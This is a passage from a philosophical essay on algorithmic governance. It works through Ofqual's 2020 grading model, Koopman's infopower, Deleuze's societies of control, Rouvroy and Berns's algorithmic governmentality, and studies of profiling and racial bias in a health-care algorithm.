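- rⱼ is the share of pupils whose GCSE results the exam boards could find. They calculated it for past and present pupils and used the lower figure.

To get *q* and *p*, the exam boards sorted pupils into ten bands by GCSE results and looked up how each band had done nationally. In Ofqual's illustration, 78.6% of pupils in the top band got an A or A*, compared with 1.1% in the bottom band. If this year's pupils had better GCSE results than their predecessors, *q* is larger than *p* and the school's grades go up. If their GCSE results were the same, the last term is zero and the school's grades match its previous results.

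Now take a class of 20 at a school that also entered 20 pupils in each of the last three years. Three of those 60, or 5%, failed, so the share who got an E (the lowest pass) or higher was 95%. Assume that this year's GCSE results are no better or worse than before. The model then predicts 95% again, and the exam boards lay the teachers' ranking over the prediction. A pupil's position is her rank minus a half, divided by the size of the class, and she gets the highest grade whose predicted share is at least as large as her position:

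- The 19th pupil is at 18.5 / 20 = 92.5%, which is below 95%, so she passes with an E.
- The 20th pupil is at 19.5 / 20 = 97.5%, which is above 95%, so she gets a U, a fail.

Her work affects her grade only through her rank. If every pupil in the class deserved at least a C, the one ranked last would still fail. To avoid failing, she would need the model to predict that at least 97.5% of the class would pass. With an *r* of 0.9, the class's GCSE results would have to put *q* about 2.8 points above *p*, and she is only one of the 20 pupils who contribute to those results. The exam boards could then move the grade boundaries for the whole country to bring the national results into line. On the scale they used, she has 50 marks and an E starts at 100, so only a large move would raise her to an E.

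The example is plausible. Ofqual illustrated the method with a class of 35 whose GCSE results were slightly better than those of earlier classes, and the pupil ranked 35th got a U.

The grade her teachers gave her has no effect in a class of this size. Ofqual let teachers' grades stand where a school's entry was too small for statistics to be reliable. It measured the size of an entry by the harmonic mean of the numbers of present and past pupils, which gives the smaller number more weight. If the mean was below 5, Ofqual used only the teachers' grades. If it was above 15, Ofqual used only the model, and between the two it combined them. The mean for our class is 30. In Latin, 72% of schools were below the lower limit, and the share of A and A* grades was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction. In mathematics, 9% of schools were below the limit, and the difference was 0.4 points.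 Private schools teach more small classes than state schools, so critics complained that the model favoured pupils who already had advantages.

### Lowered grades and the withdrawal

Schools gave out the results on 13 August. The model had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades, mostly by one grade. Ofqual's cumulative figures imply an average drop of about 0.41 of a grade per entry, after accounting for the few grades it raised. Overall results still rose, with 27.6% of entries getting an A or A*.

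Ofqual had a serious case for standardising. Some schools had judged their pupils more generously than others, and without correction a pupil at a strict school would have lost out to an equally good pupil at a lenient one. Ofqual had also tested the model on the 2019 results. Among schools with at least ten entries in a subject, the model placed more than 90% of pupils within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 subjects. But these tests assumed that schools would rank their pupils correctly, which nobody could check in 2020, and a one-grade error can lose a pupil her university place.

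In government correspondence reproduced in Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a letter writer warned before the results came out that pupils would be judged on their schools' past attainment instead of their own merit, and that the method would hurt schools that were improving. This was an objection to the method itself. Greater accuracy would not have answered it, because even a pupil who would have failed the exam could complain that she never got the chance to take it.

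Pupils protested, some of them outside the Department for Education, and the government gave way within days. A notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020) dates the decision to award the teachers' grades to 17 August. Roger Taylor, who chaired Ofqual, said the approach had caused anguish and damaged public confidence. In the end, each pupil got the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

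### Where the model normalized and where it normed

As in normalization, the predicted distribution comes from observation. The 5% share of failures predicted for our school was the share it had had in the past, not one that anyone at Ofqual thought was ideal.

The doctors Foucault describes compared the curve for infants with the general curve in order to lower the infant curve, but Ofqual's formula has no such purpose. Apart from changes in intake, it leaves every school's curve where it was, so a school where 5% of students failed goes on failing 5%. Ofqual took its norms from the figures but did not try to bring the worse figures closer to the better ones, so its method is at most half of what Foucault meant by normalization.

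The ranking belongs to normation because teachers had to order their pupils on a scale of grades that existed before any of them entered the school. The predicted distribution also became a standard of this kind once the exam boards had calculated it. It contained one U, so one pupil had to receive that grade. Doctors can lower the death rate for smallpox without knowing which child will die. The exam boards, however, had to turn a failure rate into a result for a particular pupil, and they used the ranking to do this.

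The 2020 model kept the statistics and the sorting but dropped the part of discipline that trains pupils. A pupil who fails a test normally learns what she did wrong and tries again, and the fear of failing makes her work beforehand. The pupil in 20th place could not learn from mistakes behind her calculated grade or work beforehand to raise it, although she could sit an exam in the autumn. In a normal year, exam boards also use pupils' earlier results to help set grade boundaries, but examiners look at the pupils' work as well, and a pupil's own marks decide which side of a boundary she is on.

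### Koopman and Gamez on data and biopolitics

Computers let organisations work with distributions on a scale that eighteenth-century officials could not have managed, so data systems look like the obvious modern case of biopolitics. In *How We Became Our Data* (2019), Colin Koopman argues that they also involve *infopower*, a distinct form of power that people exercise by putting others into standard data formats.

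Gamez recounts the three histories on which Koopman bases this, all from the United States and mostly from between the world wars. Officials standardised the registration of births. Psychologists broke personality down into traits that they could measure. Estate agents, as they turned themselves into a profession, recorded race as a factor in property, which helped to produce redlining, the practice of denying loans to people in Black neighbourhoods. Koopman sees these as the input, processing and output of a data system that was in place before computers. His argument runs roughly as follows:

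1. Data formats *fasten* people. They tie people to an identity, and they also speed people's passage through institutions.
2. Fastening has techniques and a history of its own, which discipline and biopower do not account for.
3. It produces a new kind of self, one made up in part of its data. A social media profile, with its ready-made categories, is Koopman's emblem of this.
4. Therefore infopower is a separate form of power, layered on top of the older ones without replacing them.

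Gamez accepts the histories and rejects the conclusion. His reply also has premises that one can set out:

1. A form of power in Foucault's sense connects techniques with a way of knowing and a kind of self. A new technique alone is not enough.
2. Koopman's "informational self" is not clearly new, because all social life gives people categories that help them do some things and stop them doing others.
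3. The drive to collect more and more digital data belongs to the history of biopolitics that Foucault told.
4. Therefore fastening is a new technique, and the data economy continues biopolitics and intensifies it.

Gamez points out that email changed how people communicate and relate to authority, yet nobody thinks we need a theory of "mailpower". He lists many powers that other writers have proposed, including psycho-power, metric power and ontopower. If every new device brings a new form of power, the term stops explaining anything. This warning seems right, but it cannot show that Koopman's proposed form of power in particular is unnecessary.

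The second premise of the reply is weaker. A conversation also offers people categories, but they can argue or change the subject, whereas a form with two boxes for sex has no place for a third answer. The form also goes into a file that strangers will consult for decades. The difference between forms and conversations is larger than Gamez allows, though it is debatable whether it makes a different kind of self.

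His position has a further difficulty. He holds that digital data have changed both what counts as knowledge and what sort of selves people are, and by his own first premise such changes mark a new form of power. He could answer that they are necessary but not sufficient, but he would then need to explain what else is required and how much biopolitics can change before it becomes something else. Foucault's biopolitics was about keeping people alive and productive. A company that adjusts its notifications to raise average use of an app by 2% is managing a distribution, but it is less obvious that it is managing life in Foucault's sense.

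Part of the disagreement is about how to count forms of power, which no evidence will settle, but the two positions also lead to different expectations. If Koopman is right, historians should find formats that changed what happened to people regardless of what their designers wanted to measure, and that kept doing so after the original purpose was gone. Gamez's view would gain support if formats followed the needs of population statistics, and if people who live with data systems mainly came to see themselves in terms of risks and averages.

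The birth certificate supports both of them to some extent. American reformers of the 1910s campaigned for registration partly because nobody could calculate infant mortality without knowing how many infants had been born, which is a clear example of biopolitics. England had done something similar much earlier. Foucault mentions that its first tables of deaths appeared in the sixteenth century, and only during major epidemics. But the American certificate now also has uses unrelated to infant mortality. An adult may need one to get a passport, for example.

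Ofqual's formula also depends on *r*, which measures how many pupils the exam boards could match to a GCSE record. If they could match nobody in a class, *r* is zero and the class gets exactly the grades of its predecessors, however able its pupils are. Ofqual also reports that some candidates could not get a grade from a school at all, so they had no place in the distribution. Koopman's concept of formatting describes their situation better than biopolitics does, even if one agrees with Gamez that formatting is a technique and not a form of power.

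## Algorithmic governmentality: definition and argument

The institutions Foucault studied mostly judge people at intervals. A pupil sits an exam and waits months for the next, and Ofqual ran its model for a single summer's grades. The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who had been close to Foucault, described a kind of power that operates continuously.

### From the mould to the data double

Deleuze (1990) argued in *Postscript on the Societies of Control* that the closed institutions of discipline were in permanent crisis and that "societies of control" were replacing them. He compared a school or a barracks to a mould, which gives everyone inside it a fixed shape. He described control as a modulation, like a mould that keeps changing shape. In his example of wages, a factory kept pay as low as possible for workers who could strike together, while a corporation adjusts each salary to merit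 and sets colleagues against one another. Similarly, training that never ends replaces school, and continuous control replaces the examination.

Disciplinary institutions identified a person by a signature and by a number that gave his place in a mass. Control relies on a code, a password that grants or refuses access. Félix Guattari, Deleuze's frequent co-author, imagined a city where residents need an electronic card to leave their flat, street or neighbourhood, and where the card may open a barrier one day but not the next. For Deleuze, the barrier matters less than the computer that tracks where everyone is. He called a person handled by such a system a "dividual", someone divided into data, because "individual" means undivided. He also cited a new form of medicine that identifies people at risk before they fall ill, much as a fraud score is used to pick out claimants before anyone has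 found fraud. He admitted that these were "very small examples", and he did not think that computers had caused the shift from discipline to control.

Ten years later, the sociologists Haggerty and Ericson (2000) applied Deleuze and Guattari's ideas to surveillance in *The surveillant assemblage*. They objected that Orwell's Big Brother and Foucault's panopticon had dominated the subject, although neither image captures how once-separate surveillance systems had begun to converge. For example, a shop records what a woman buys, a phone company records where her phone is, and a bank records what she owes. Whoever combines these records gets a "data double" of her and can act on it, even though there is no central watchtower and nobody planned the whole system. Abbey and Akbari (2025), in *A Critique of Surveillant Assemblage*, say the idea has greatly influenced surveillance studies and add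 feminist and other theories to it.

To predict what one woman will do next, a company needs other people's records as well as the double made from her own. It also needs a way to use thousands of these records to make a decision about her.

### The definition

Rouvroy and Berns (2013), in *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation*, described how this happens and how they thought it affected people. They had been working towards the concept for some years. According to *Algorithmic governance*, they used the phrase *gouvernance algorithmique* in 2009, and their 2013 article refers to pieces from 2009 and 2010 on what they called the statistical body.

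Rouvroy and Berns define algorithmic governmentality as a type of rationality that rests on the automated collection, aggregation and analysis of massive quantities of data to model, anticipate and affect possible behaviour in advance. "Rationality" here refers to a way of thinking about how to govern, which a police force, a supermarket and a hospital can share, rather than to a particular machine. "Possible behaviour" includes things that people have not done and may never do, so this kind of government deals with tendencies rather than with alleged offences, as a court does.

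They also call this rationality "(a)normative or (a)political". The brackets are awkward but useful. People still get sorted, and some do worse than others, so norms of a sort are in force, but nobody seems to have set those norms or made a political decision.

Rouvroy and Berns say that the concept corresponds fairly well to Foucault's mechanism of security, which he illustrated with smallpox, but they claim a new break within it. The eighteenth-century doctors worked with groups that anyone could recognise, such as children under three, and wanted to bring them closer to the average. A profile may consist of forty traits with no name for the people who share them, and the system that uses it need not bring them closer to anything.

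### Three stages and the price of a life insurance policy

Rouvroy and Berns divide the process into three stages, which blend together in practice. They examine what happens to the person concerned at each stage and find that the process bypasses her every time.

Insurance pricing shows how this works. *The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2016) discusses life insurers that might search online forums and mailing lists for victims of domestic violence. The text comes from a talk Rouvroy gave in Paris in 2014 and her debate afterwards with the philosopher Bernard Stiegler. In a 2020 interview with Green European Journal, *Algorithmic Governmentality and the Death of Politics*, Rouvroy mentions other signals that an insurer could connect with early death, such as what people eat, whom they associate with and whether they stay up all night watching Netflix.

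Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers of the same age, each insured for €100,000 for one year. It expects two to die and so to pay out €200,000. Ignoring costs and profit, it charges each customer €200. One customer is a woman whose partner beats her. She has asked for advice on a forum, and she often watches films at three in the morning because she cannot sleep.

**Collection.** Governments gather data for security and budgeting, companies gather it for marketing and stock control, and people post a lot of it themselves. Rouvroy and Berns stress that organisations store the data by default, before anyone knows what it will be good for. They describe it as traces that people leave behind rather than information they hand over. The woman wrote her post for other users of the forum, not for an insurer, but nobody exactly stole it from her, which would have given her something to resist. Most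 traces also look trivial on their own, so few people mind leaving them. At this stage, the process bypasses her ability to consent or refuse.

**Data mining.** Software then searches the stored data for correlations. Traditional statistics starts with a hypothesis and tests it, but in data mining, according to Rouvroy and Berns, the hypotheses come from the data. Nobody at the insurer needs to have thought about domestic violence. The software finds that certain forums, purchases and late nights correlate with more death claims, and on that basis it gives 900 customers a risk of 0.1% and the other 100, including the woman, 1.1%. That again makes two expected deaths, 0.9 plus 1.1. The insurer has not asked her about her life, and no employee has had to form an opinion of people like her and perhaps defend it later.

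Knowledge of this kind can look perfectly objective because so few people were involved in producing it. The article disagrees with Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, who wrote that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves". It argues that such knowledge consists only of correlations, that acting on a correlation can help to make it true, and that decisions with legal or other serious effects on people should not rest on automated processing alone.

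**Action on behaviour.** The insurer now charges the 900 customers €100 each and the other 100 customers €1,100 each. The woman sees her price and can look up what she wrote on the forum, but she cannot see the profile, which exists only because the insurer compared her data with everyone else's. Nobody has accused her of anything or told her to live differently, and she can pay or go without insurance.

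Rouvroy and Berns remark in a note that exact pricing destroys the idea of insurance. This holds in the extreme case. If the insurer knew which two of its thousand customers would die, it would charge them €100,000 each and the other 998 nothing, and nobody would have a reason to buy a policy. Real models are far less precise. A price of €1,100 still pools the risk of 100 people, about 99 of whom will survive the year. But each improvement in the model shifts costs from most customers to a few. The insurer can present this shift as better measurement, although how much people should pay for one another's bad luck is a political question.

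Rouvroy and Berns's flight example shows power working on people's surroundings and bypassing their judgement more clearly than insurance pricing does, since a customer can at least think an insurance price over. You find a flight from Brussels to Pisa for €180, check another airline, and return half an hour later to a price of €230. The website has profiled you as a "captive traveller" and raised the price so that you will buy in alarm before it rises again. From a different computer, the ticket still costs €180. Rouvroy and Berns name no airline and report no test, and in French they use a conditional verb for the claim that such pricing is already in use. The example still illustrates their argument, because the price is arranged to make the traveller act on reflex. They expect more of this as sensors spread and surroundings adjust in real time, making disobedience unlikely without forcing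 anyone.

### The argument, premise by premise

So far this is a description, and an insurer could read it without embarrassment. The case for worrying about it runs roughly as follows:

1. Profiles come from correlations that software finds in data, whereas older statistics rested on conventions that people could debate.
2. A profile relates a person to a changing set of measurements, and to no average or general norm.
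3. Whoever uses the profile acts on the person's environment and does not appeal to her understanding or her will.
4. The system takes in its errors as new data, so errors do not call it into question.
5. People become subjects partly through occasions on which they reflect, account for themselves or dispute a norm.
6. Therefore people whom others govern in this way lose occasions through which they become subjects.

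Rouvroy and Berns do not number their premises, and they state the fifth only in passing. They say that subjectification, the process by which people come to understand and conduct themselves as a certain kind of person, requires a moment of reflection, criticism and recalcitrance.

The first premise draws on Alain Desrosières, a French historian of statistics to whose memory they dedicated the article. He held that statistics depend on conventions of equivalence, agreements to count different things as the same. Before anyone can publish an unemployment rate, for instance, somebody has to decide whether a man who worked two hours last week was unemployed. A minister can then cite the rate in a debate, and an opponent can attack the definition behind it. People who share the profile "moved house and declared late" have no definition to attack. (Critics reply that choosing a target variable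 is itself a convention.)

The background to the second premise is the "average man" of Adolphe Quetelet, a nineteenth-century Belgian statistician. Quetelet thought that someone with all the average qualities of his time would represent everything great, beautiful and good. Hardly anybody resembled this man, and people could define themselves against him. A profile is harder to reject. Rouvroy pointed out in 2014 that statisticians used to discard cases far from the average as noise. Profiling systems use those cases, so a profile may come to fit the person it describes like "a second skin", and refusing it would then mean refusing to be oneself.

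A comparison with law illustrates the third premise. A speed limit is public and set in advance, and a driver can break it, risk a fine, and argue in court that the limit on that road is absurd. If cars cannot exceed the limit, no driver is prosecuted for speeding, so no judge hears that argument. Rouvroy regards this as a loss even if everyone drives more safely, because people interpret and change norms partly through disputes over disobedience.

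Rouvroy and Berns support their conclusion by comparing algorithmic government with older practices that each produced a kind of subject. Confession produced people who examined their own souls, law produced people who cared about equal treatment and fair procedure, and even the idea of the average man produced people who insisted that they were different. The woman with the €1,100 premium cannot examine herself in light of her profile or insist that it is inaccurate, because she does not know it exists.

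Rouvroy and Berns state the article's conclusion in a stronger and a weaker form. In one place they write that algorithmic governmentality produces no subjectification, and in others that it makes the processes and occasions of subjectification rarer. Only the weaker form is a claim about people's lives as a whole. Even if the first four premises were true of every insurer and bank in the country, their customers would still have occasions for subjectification elsewhere, such as quarrelling with their parents, going to church and contesting parking fines.

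### Errors and the 880 claimants

Rouvroy and Berns give two reasons for the premise about errors. First, a learning system uses every misfire to refine its profiles. Second, they say that in the prevention of fraud, crime and terrorism, nobody will ever treat false positives as misfires, because the system screens people rather than diagnosing them. It is meant to miss no true case, whatever the rate of false positives.

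At its 5% threshold, the imaginary benefits office wrongly flags 880 people and still misses 80 frauds. Even the 1% threshold misses some, so the office would have to investigate all 10,000 claimants to catch every fraud. No office can afford to do that. The phrase "whatever the rate" is therefore an exaggeration, because offices have to count false positives at least as an expense.

The distinction between screening and diagnosis is still useful because it explains how the office can excuse the 880. In medicine, a positive screening test leads to a second test, which takes up a healthy patient's afternoon and may cause some worry. An official can similarly say that a flag accuses nobody and only starts a check. But this office withholds payment during the check, so the claimant is penalised at the screening stage, before the office has diagnosed anything.

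A system can learn from its misfires only if somebody discovers them. If investigators clear the 880 people and record the fact, next year's model can learn from those errors. It cannot learn from the 80 frauds that the office missed, or from a case in which an investigator wrongly concluded that a claimant had cheated. These errors become part of the office's data without being corrected. This is in some ways worse than what Rouvroy and Berns describe, since they write as though such systems improved with use.

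Suppose the office does notice the 880 and raises its threshold to 20%. With a similar set of claimants next year, the official can report that false positives are down by almost three quarters. But none of the 880 has received an explanation or an apology, and the one who fell behind with her rent is still behind. The premise seems right to me here, as far as it goes, because a complaint about an injustice has turned into an adjustment of a setting.

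People harmed by a system's errors can still bring it down when they find one another. England's pupils all received their calculated grades on the same day and could protest together. The benefits office sends its letters one at a time, so each claimant may well conclude that she was unlucky. The premise describes her situation much better than the pupils', and learning from data does not explain the difference.

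### Why differences matter: Simondon

To explain what people lose, Rouvroy and Berns turn to the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989). Simondon began with the process by which individuals form, which he called individuation, instead of assuming, as we usually do, that individuals exist first and then enter into relations. He thought that individuation needs a tension between things that do not yet fit together. His word for this tension, *disparation*, comes from the study of vision. Each eye receives a slightly different flat image, and the brain resolves the mismatch by seeing depth, which neither image contains and which would not appear if the images were identical.

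Groups can form in a similar way. In a block of flats with one boiler, some tenants may always be too hot and others too cold. They have to hold a meeting, where they may find out that they all have the same complaint about the rent and start a tenants' association. If the building instead has a heating system that learns each household's habits and adjusts every radiator separately, everyone is comfortable and the meeting never takes place. On this account, profiling settles differences before people have to deal with them, so people never become what they might have become by dealing with them.

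Rouvroy and Berns add that algorithmic government aims at relations rather than individuals. A piece of data connects two things, a profile connects such connections, and the action that follows changes how a person is connected to her surroundings. Rouvroy and Berns think this only superficially resembles the ideas of Simondon and of Deleuze and Guattari, who had proposed the *rhizome*, a network with no centre or hierarchy, as an alternative to social orders shaped like a tree. Profiling has no average man at the top, and a person with a dozen profiles is a multitude of a kind, but all twelve refer back to her own tendencies, and she meets nobody else in them. Rouvroy later gave the example of an online bookshop that recommends what similar readers have bought. The customer may feel that she belongs to a community, but she has no way of meeting its other members.

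The article ends with questions about whether such a network could free anyone, which it acknowledges it has not answered. It does defend "the common", the space where people who differ have to address one another. Data protection law mostly protects each individual separately. The article does not call this pointless, but argues that it misses the problem, since every tenant in a building could have perfect control of her own heating data and the tenants would still not meet to talk to one another.

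Simondon helps to explain how an accurate and fair system could do harm, which complaints about bias or privacy do not. But such a system may not do this harm in practice. The tenants might have started their association over the broken lift. The article has no evidence on whether people whom companies and governments profile heavily meet, argue and organise less than others, which is what one would need to know to settle the question.

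### What the theory does not claim

Although one of the article's headings asks about a government "without a subject", Rouvroy and Berns rule out near the beginning the idea that machines govern by themselves. They do not claim that the systems arise independently of human intention, or that applications in security, marketing and entertainment meet no demand from the people involved. They add in a note that even highly autonomous machines reflect their designers' expectations. They leave the designers aside because they want to write about something else, so the official who settled on 5% cannot use their theory as an excuse.

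Rouvroy and Berns also reject two popular views of personalisation as equally wrong. The first is that it puts the individual at the centre, as in IBM's marketing, where the customer is king and no longer even has to express his wishes. They answer that personalisation only divides the market very finely, and that sellers use it to adapt people's desires to what is on offer. The second is that the individual is dissolving into data. They find this "impressive" but far from obvious, because many people on social networks work hard on who they are, and surroundings that make trivial choices for us may leave us free for more interesting ones.

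Rouvroy and Berns argue that power now reaches people mainly through their profiles, regardless of what those people understand or want. This does not mean that people *are* their profiles, or that the systems fully control them. The problem is that our "statistical double" is too detached from us and we have no relationship with it. Someone who counts her own steps and measures her own sleep does have such a relationship. She knows the norm and thinks about it, so Rouvroy and Berns treat self-tracking as a different phenomenon from the one they describe.

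They hedge more than their conclusions suggest, writing that the new statistics *seem* to grasp social reality directly and that norms *seem* to emerge from reality itself. In 2014 Rouvroy distinguished more sharply between the practice of data scientists, who do a lot of skilled work to clean and sort data, and a "Big Data ideology" in which raw data come straight from nature. This makes the first premise more believable but also weaker. If profiles only seem to be free of conventions, a determined critic can still find those conventions, even though most people no longer see them.

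### Rouvroy's later statements

The 2014 talk added a distinction between prevention and pre-emption. Prevention acts on causes, as when a doctor treats high blood pressure to avert a stroke. Pre-emption changes the environment so that something can or cannot happen, and it needs no theory of causes. An insurer that refuses a policy to a victim of violence avoids paying out if she dies, but does nothing to make her safer. Rouvroy objected that such a company treats a person who might die early as almost dead already, and argued that people should be able *not* to be judged for everything they are likely to do or suffer. She doubted that the law yet protected this.

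In the same talk she said that a score can also put pressure on the person who is supposed to use it. A judge remains free to release a prisoner against a system's recommendation, but if the prisoner offends again, the judge takes the blame personally. He runs no such risk if he follows the recommendation.

Foucault argued that discipline makes bodies docile to a norm. She also proposed the reverse for algorithmic governmentality, which adapts norms to the body. This is close to Deleuze's idea of a mould that keeps changing shape. It would explain why the airline in the article has no fixed idea of the right price and charges each traveller as much as they will pay.

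Stiegler objected that the processes Rouvroy described are irrational and self-destructive, so that algorithmic governmentality "can only lead to failure". He borrowed Kant's distinction between the understanding, which analyses and can be automated, and reason, which decides. As evidence he cited the 2008 financial crisis, when Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, told Congress that he had been wrong to trust automated models. As Stiegler recounted it, those models rested on only twenty years of data. The crisis is also a good counterexample to the premise about errors, since the losses were too large to treat as a few more observations. Stiegler wanted people to build machines that leave room for interpretation and allow people to interrupt the automation, rather than to ban data systems. Rouvroy accepted much of this. She looked for resistance in failure, and in birth,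 illness and pain, which affect people in ways that are not wholly predictable.

Her explanation of the causes has changed. In 2014 she called data mining a symptom and blamed lazy thinking that makes people leave decisions to algorithms. That explains little, since people were presumably lazy before computers. In 2020 she told the Green European Journal that the systems draw on a wish from the 1960s and 1970s to be governed only by oneself and never treated as part of a class or group. She said neoliberalism had turned this wish into an extreme individualism in which everyone pays for himself.

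Her definition has also changed. In the interview, she defines algorithmic governmentality as a government of the social world based on algorithmic processing "rather than on politics, law, and social norms". The benefits office qualifies under the 2013 definition but would not under this one, because it enforces a law against fraud that a parliament passed. The 2013 definition is more useful, since most public systems that score people do so to carry out some law.

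She accepted in the interview that it can be good for insurers to adjust car premiums to how people drive, but found it highly problematic when they adjust premiums to what people buy at the supermarket. She did not say what makes the difference. Since both practices reduce the sharing of risk, a more likely reason is that fast driving causes accidents and a driver who knows what the insurer measures can slow down, while a shopper may be paying for a correlation that neither the shopper nor the insurer can explain. If so, she is objecting to government by unexplained correlation, and an insurer could partly address this by using only factors whose effect it can justify to the customer.

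In her view, the EU's data protection law came too late and focuses too much on the individual, while these systems get their power from modelling collective behaviour. She called for strong competition law and real financial penalties, and suggested that governments stop treating data as a resource and handle it more like toxic waste.

### Related terms

Algorithmic governance is the broadest of the neighbouring terms and covers most ways in which software orders social life. The paper *Algorithmic governance* names the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig as a direct predecessor. His slogan "code is law" meant that software regulates behaviour alongside law, markets and social norms. A fixed speed limiter in a car is a good example. It is not a case of algorithmic governmentality, because it uses no profile and gathers no information about the driver, although both the limiter and algorithmic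 governmentality leave people no opportunity to disobey.

In 2013, the publisher Tim O'Reilly recommended *algorithmic regulation*, in which governments state the outcome they want, continuously measure whether they are getting it, and adjust their rules accordingly. The legal scholar Karen Yeung later made it an analytical term for systems that manage risk or change behaviour by continually generating knowledge from data to reach a goal set in advance. This goal separates her concept from the theory of Rouvroy and Berns, who fear that the very idea of a project is disappearing, because people can rethink a project when it fails. The benefits office has the goal of reducing fraud, and in that respect Yeung's term suits it better than theirs.

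*Surveillance capitalism* is Shoshana Zuboff's term for an economic system. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Zuboff, an American business scholar, argues that companies take human experience as free raw material, turn it into predictions of behaviour, and sell these to other businesses. The benefits office sells nothing, so it falls outside her theory, although its model may closely resemble a retailer's. When the Green European Journal brought up Zuboff's book, Rouvroy did not dispute that industrial interests decide what the systems optimise, but she said later in the interview that big tech was not the cause. Breaking up the largest companies would do a lot to curb surveillance capitalism as Zuboff describes it. But if Rouvroy is right about the cause, public offices and smaller firms would still profile people in much the same way. It is therefore a little surprising that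 competition law comes first among Rouvroy's own remedies.

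## Do statistical profiles do away with norms?

Rouvroy and Berns's argument needs its second premise, that a profile relates a person to other people's data and to no prior norm. If there is a norm behind the profile, the people it sorts can dispute that norm and ask who chose it. Rouvroy and Berns say profiles are independent of prior norms mainly because the systems learn. They call the resulting norms immanent, meaning that they arise from life itself without anyone evaluating or deliberating.

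The claim sounds stronger in English than in French because Liz Carey-Libbrecht's translation, *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation* (2013), leaves out the "seem" that qualifies it in the French article. But the translation is not the only source of the bolder reading, since Rouvroy herself titled a 2018 article *Governing Without Norms*.

### How a website visitor becomes "male"

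The best support for the premise comes from online marketing. *A New Algorithmic Identity* (Cheney-Lippold, 2011) describes how marketing and web analytics companies infer users' identities, including whether they are male or female, largely from the websites they visit.

Quantcast, a company that measures website audiences, has published figures that show what such an inference can draw on. By its estimates, 96.7% of the traffic at Server Fault, a forum for system administrators, was male. At Apartment Therapy, a site about home decoration, 82.8% was female, and at the discount shop Zulily 95.8%. Quantcast keeps its models to itself, but a simple version needs only multiplication. Assume that equal numbers of men and women are online, and that among people of the same sex a visit to one site does not make a visit to another more or less likely. Each visit then changes the odds that a visitor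 is male:

- After Server Fault, the odds are 96.7 / 3.3, or about 29 to 1 that the visitor is male.
- After Apartment Therapy, they are 29 × (17.2 / 82.8), or about 6 to 1 that the visitor is male.
- After Zulily, they are 6 × (4.2 / 95.8), or about 4 to 1 that the visitor is female.

The visitor may only have looked for a lamp and a winter coat. The company can then add the newly labelled visitor to its data and recalculate the figures for all three sites, so the meaning of "male" changes as people's habits change. In an article for The Society Pages, a sociology site, the philosopher Robin James gives the example of the cartoon *My Little Pony*, which was made for young girls and gained a following among grown men. An interest in the show can count as feminine in one user's profile and masculine in another's, depending on what else they look at. James points out that the definition is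 circular, since maleness is whatever the users labelled male do, and that this circularity makes it useful to marketers.

Cheney-Lippold borrowed Deleuze's word "modulation" for this mutual adjustment. James saw it in her own Facebook feed, which was full of advertisements for baby products because she was a woman in her mid-thirties with a partner. She clicked the feedback boxes to say that she had no children and did not want any. A disciplinary institution might have tried to make her a more conventional woman, but in her view Facebook would much rather show her the combat boots she might buy. As one would expect from the premise, no one compared her with an ideal woman.

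The label itself stays fixed, however. Whatever "male" comes to include, Quantcast still reports its audiences as percentages of men and women. Another article on The Society Pages argues that Twitter looked for users who matched preset masculine and feminine patterns, rather than for whatever patterns of gender its users might follow. Where Twitter could not predict a user's gender reliably, it made no prediction.

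The company also needs some people whose sex it knows from another source, such as a survey or a registration form. If it trained its model only on the model's own guesses, "male" could come to mean "interested in sport", and nobody at the company would notice. So before the company collects any browsing data, somebody has decided that sex is worth predicting, that it has two values, and which source to trust for it. This is a convention of equivalence like those Desrosières found in official statistics, since it treats a stock trader and a teenage gamer as the same for the purpose of selling to them.

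### Profiles without labels

Rouvroy and Berns could reply that many profiles have no label. In clustering, a computer groups customers by how similar their data are, producing groups such as "segment 17" that nobody defined beforehand. Such groups are the purest case of relating people only to one another.

But similarity also depends on a choice. Take three customers. Anna is 30 and spends €1,000 a year, Ben is 60 and spends €1,050, and Clara is 32 and spends €1,400. A common measure of distance squares the difference in each trait, adds the squares and takes the root. If spending is measured in euros, Anna is about 58 units from Ben and 400 from Clara, so she is grouped with Ben. If it is measured in hundreds of euros, she is 30 units from Ben and about 4.5 from Clara, so she is grouped with Clara. The data do not determine how many euros are equivalent to a year of age, so an analyst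 has to decide, usually by adopting a standard way of rescaling. The analyst also chooses which traits to include and often how many segments to look for.

The claim that profiles cannot be reduced to any average is also hard to reconcile with the mathematics. Suppose a computer gives a group of past claimants a single score, *s*, and *y* is 1 for each claimant with recorded fraud and 0 for the others. The score that minimises the sum of the squared errors, Σ(y − s)², is the mean of *y*, which is the share of the group with recorded fraud. A score of 5.2% for claimants who moved house and declared income late is therefore an estimate of an average among people with those two traits.

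Quetelet had one average man, whereas the benefits office, with its three yes-or-no features, has eight averages, one for each combination. With 300 such features there are far more combinations than people who have ever lived, so the computer has to estimate most of the averages from similar cases. Rouvroy and Berns are right that nobody could define themselves against all these averages, as people once did against the average man. Profiling still uses averages, but no longer a single one that everyone could recognise.

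None of this yet shows a norm in the sense of a standard for comparing and ranking people. The main objection is that the people who build predictive systems introduce such standards when they choose a target variable, accept past decisions as training labels, set a threshold, and decide what counts as fair.

### The target: cost in place of illness

American hospitals and insurers use software to find patients with complicated needs, then offer them extra help such as dedicated nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used product with records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically put patients with scores in the top 3% forward for the extra help and asked doctors to consider others with scores above the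 55th percentile.

The software did not use race as an input. Yet among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. This happened because the developers had trained the model to predict how much a patient's care would cost in the following year. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. The score predicted cost well, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same.

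The researchers then trained their own models on the same kind of data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of patients when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the software's manufacturer on a target that combined health and cost. In a test on national data, this target reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

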